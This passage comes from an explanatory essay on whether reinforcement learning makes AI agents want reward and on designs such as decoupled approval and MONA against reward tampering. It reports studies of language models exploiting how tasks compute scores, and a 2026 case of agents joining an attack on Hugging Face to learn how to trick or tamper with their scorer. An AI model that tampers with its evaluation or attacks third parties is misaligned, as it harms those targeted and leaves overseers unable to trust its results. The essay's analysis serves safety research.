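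This is less discouraging than it sounds, because best-of-N sampling can only choose among answers the model already gives. With reinforcement learning, the model might discover good answers without the word, which an independent reward model should score slightly higher. The researchers did not test this.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner raised a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and that the resulting agent need not want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If trained agents are rarely reward optimizers, designs against reward tampering might seem to guard against a motive that few agents have.

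The designs don't depend on that motive. Uesato and colleagues analyse what each update strengthens, which fits well with Turner's account of reward as a cause of behaviour.

But if, as he argues, rewarding tampering doesn't necessarily make an agent want reward, then an agent could still want reward under designs that don't reward tampering. A model trained with decoupled approval might end up trying to help its user, win the supervisor's approval or pass tests. These goals could all produce the same behaviour on every training task but different behaviour when a new opportunity to tamper arises. Language models are also trained on text about reward and evaluation before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing interest in scores.

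Whether the argument applies depends on the algorithm. Turner later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without using a model of the world to plan ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disputes the claim for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Current-reward-function optimization in its original form is a clear exception, because its designers wrote the search that picks its plans and therefore know what it optimizes. Developers who apply decoupled approval or MONA to a language model can't infer the model's goals in the same way.

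The evidence from language models is mixed. After training, Yudelson and Ivanov's models sought reward more than before when it was obvious how a task calculated it. On less familiar tasks, they often tried one exploit and stopped, or never looked for the code that calculated their score. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

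Stated reasons like these don't show whether a model pursues a high score as a final goal, as a means to something else or as part of a learned routine for finishing tasks. Any of the three could lead it to tamper after training, even if its developers never rewarded tampering.
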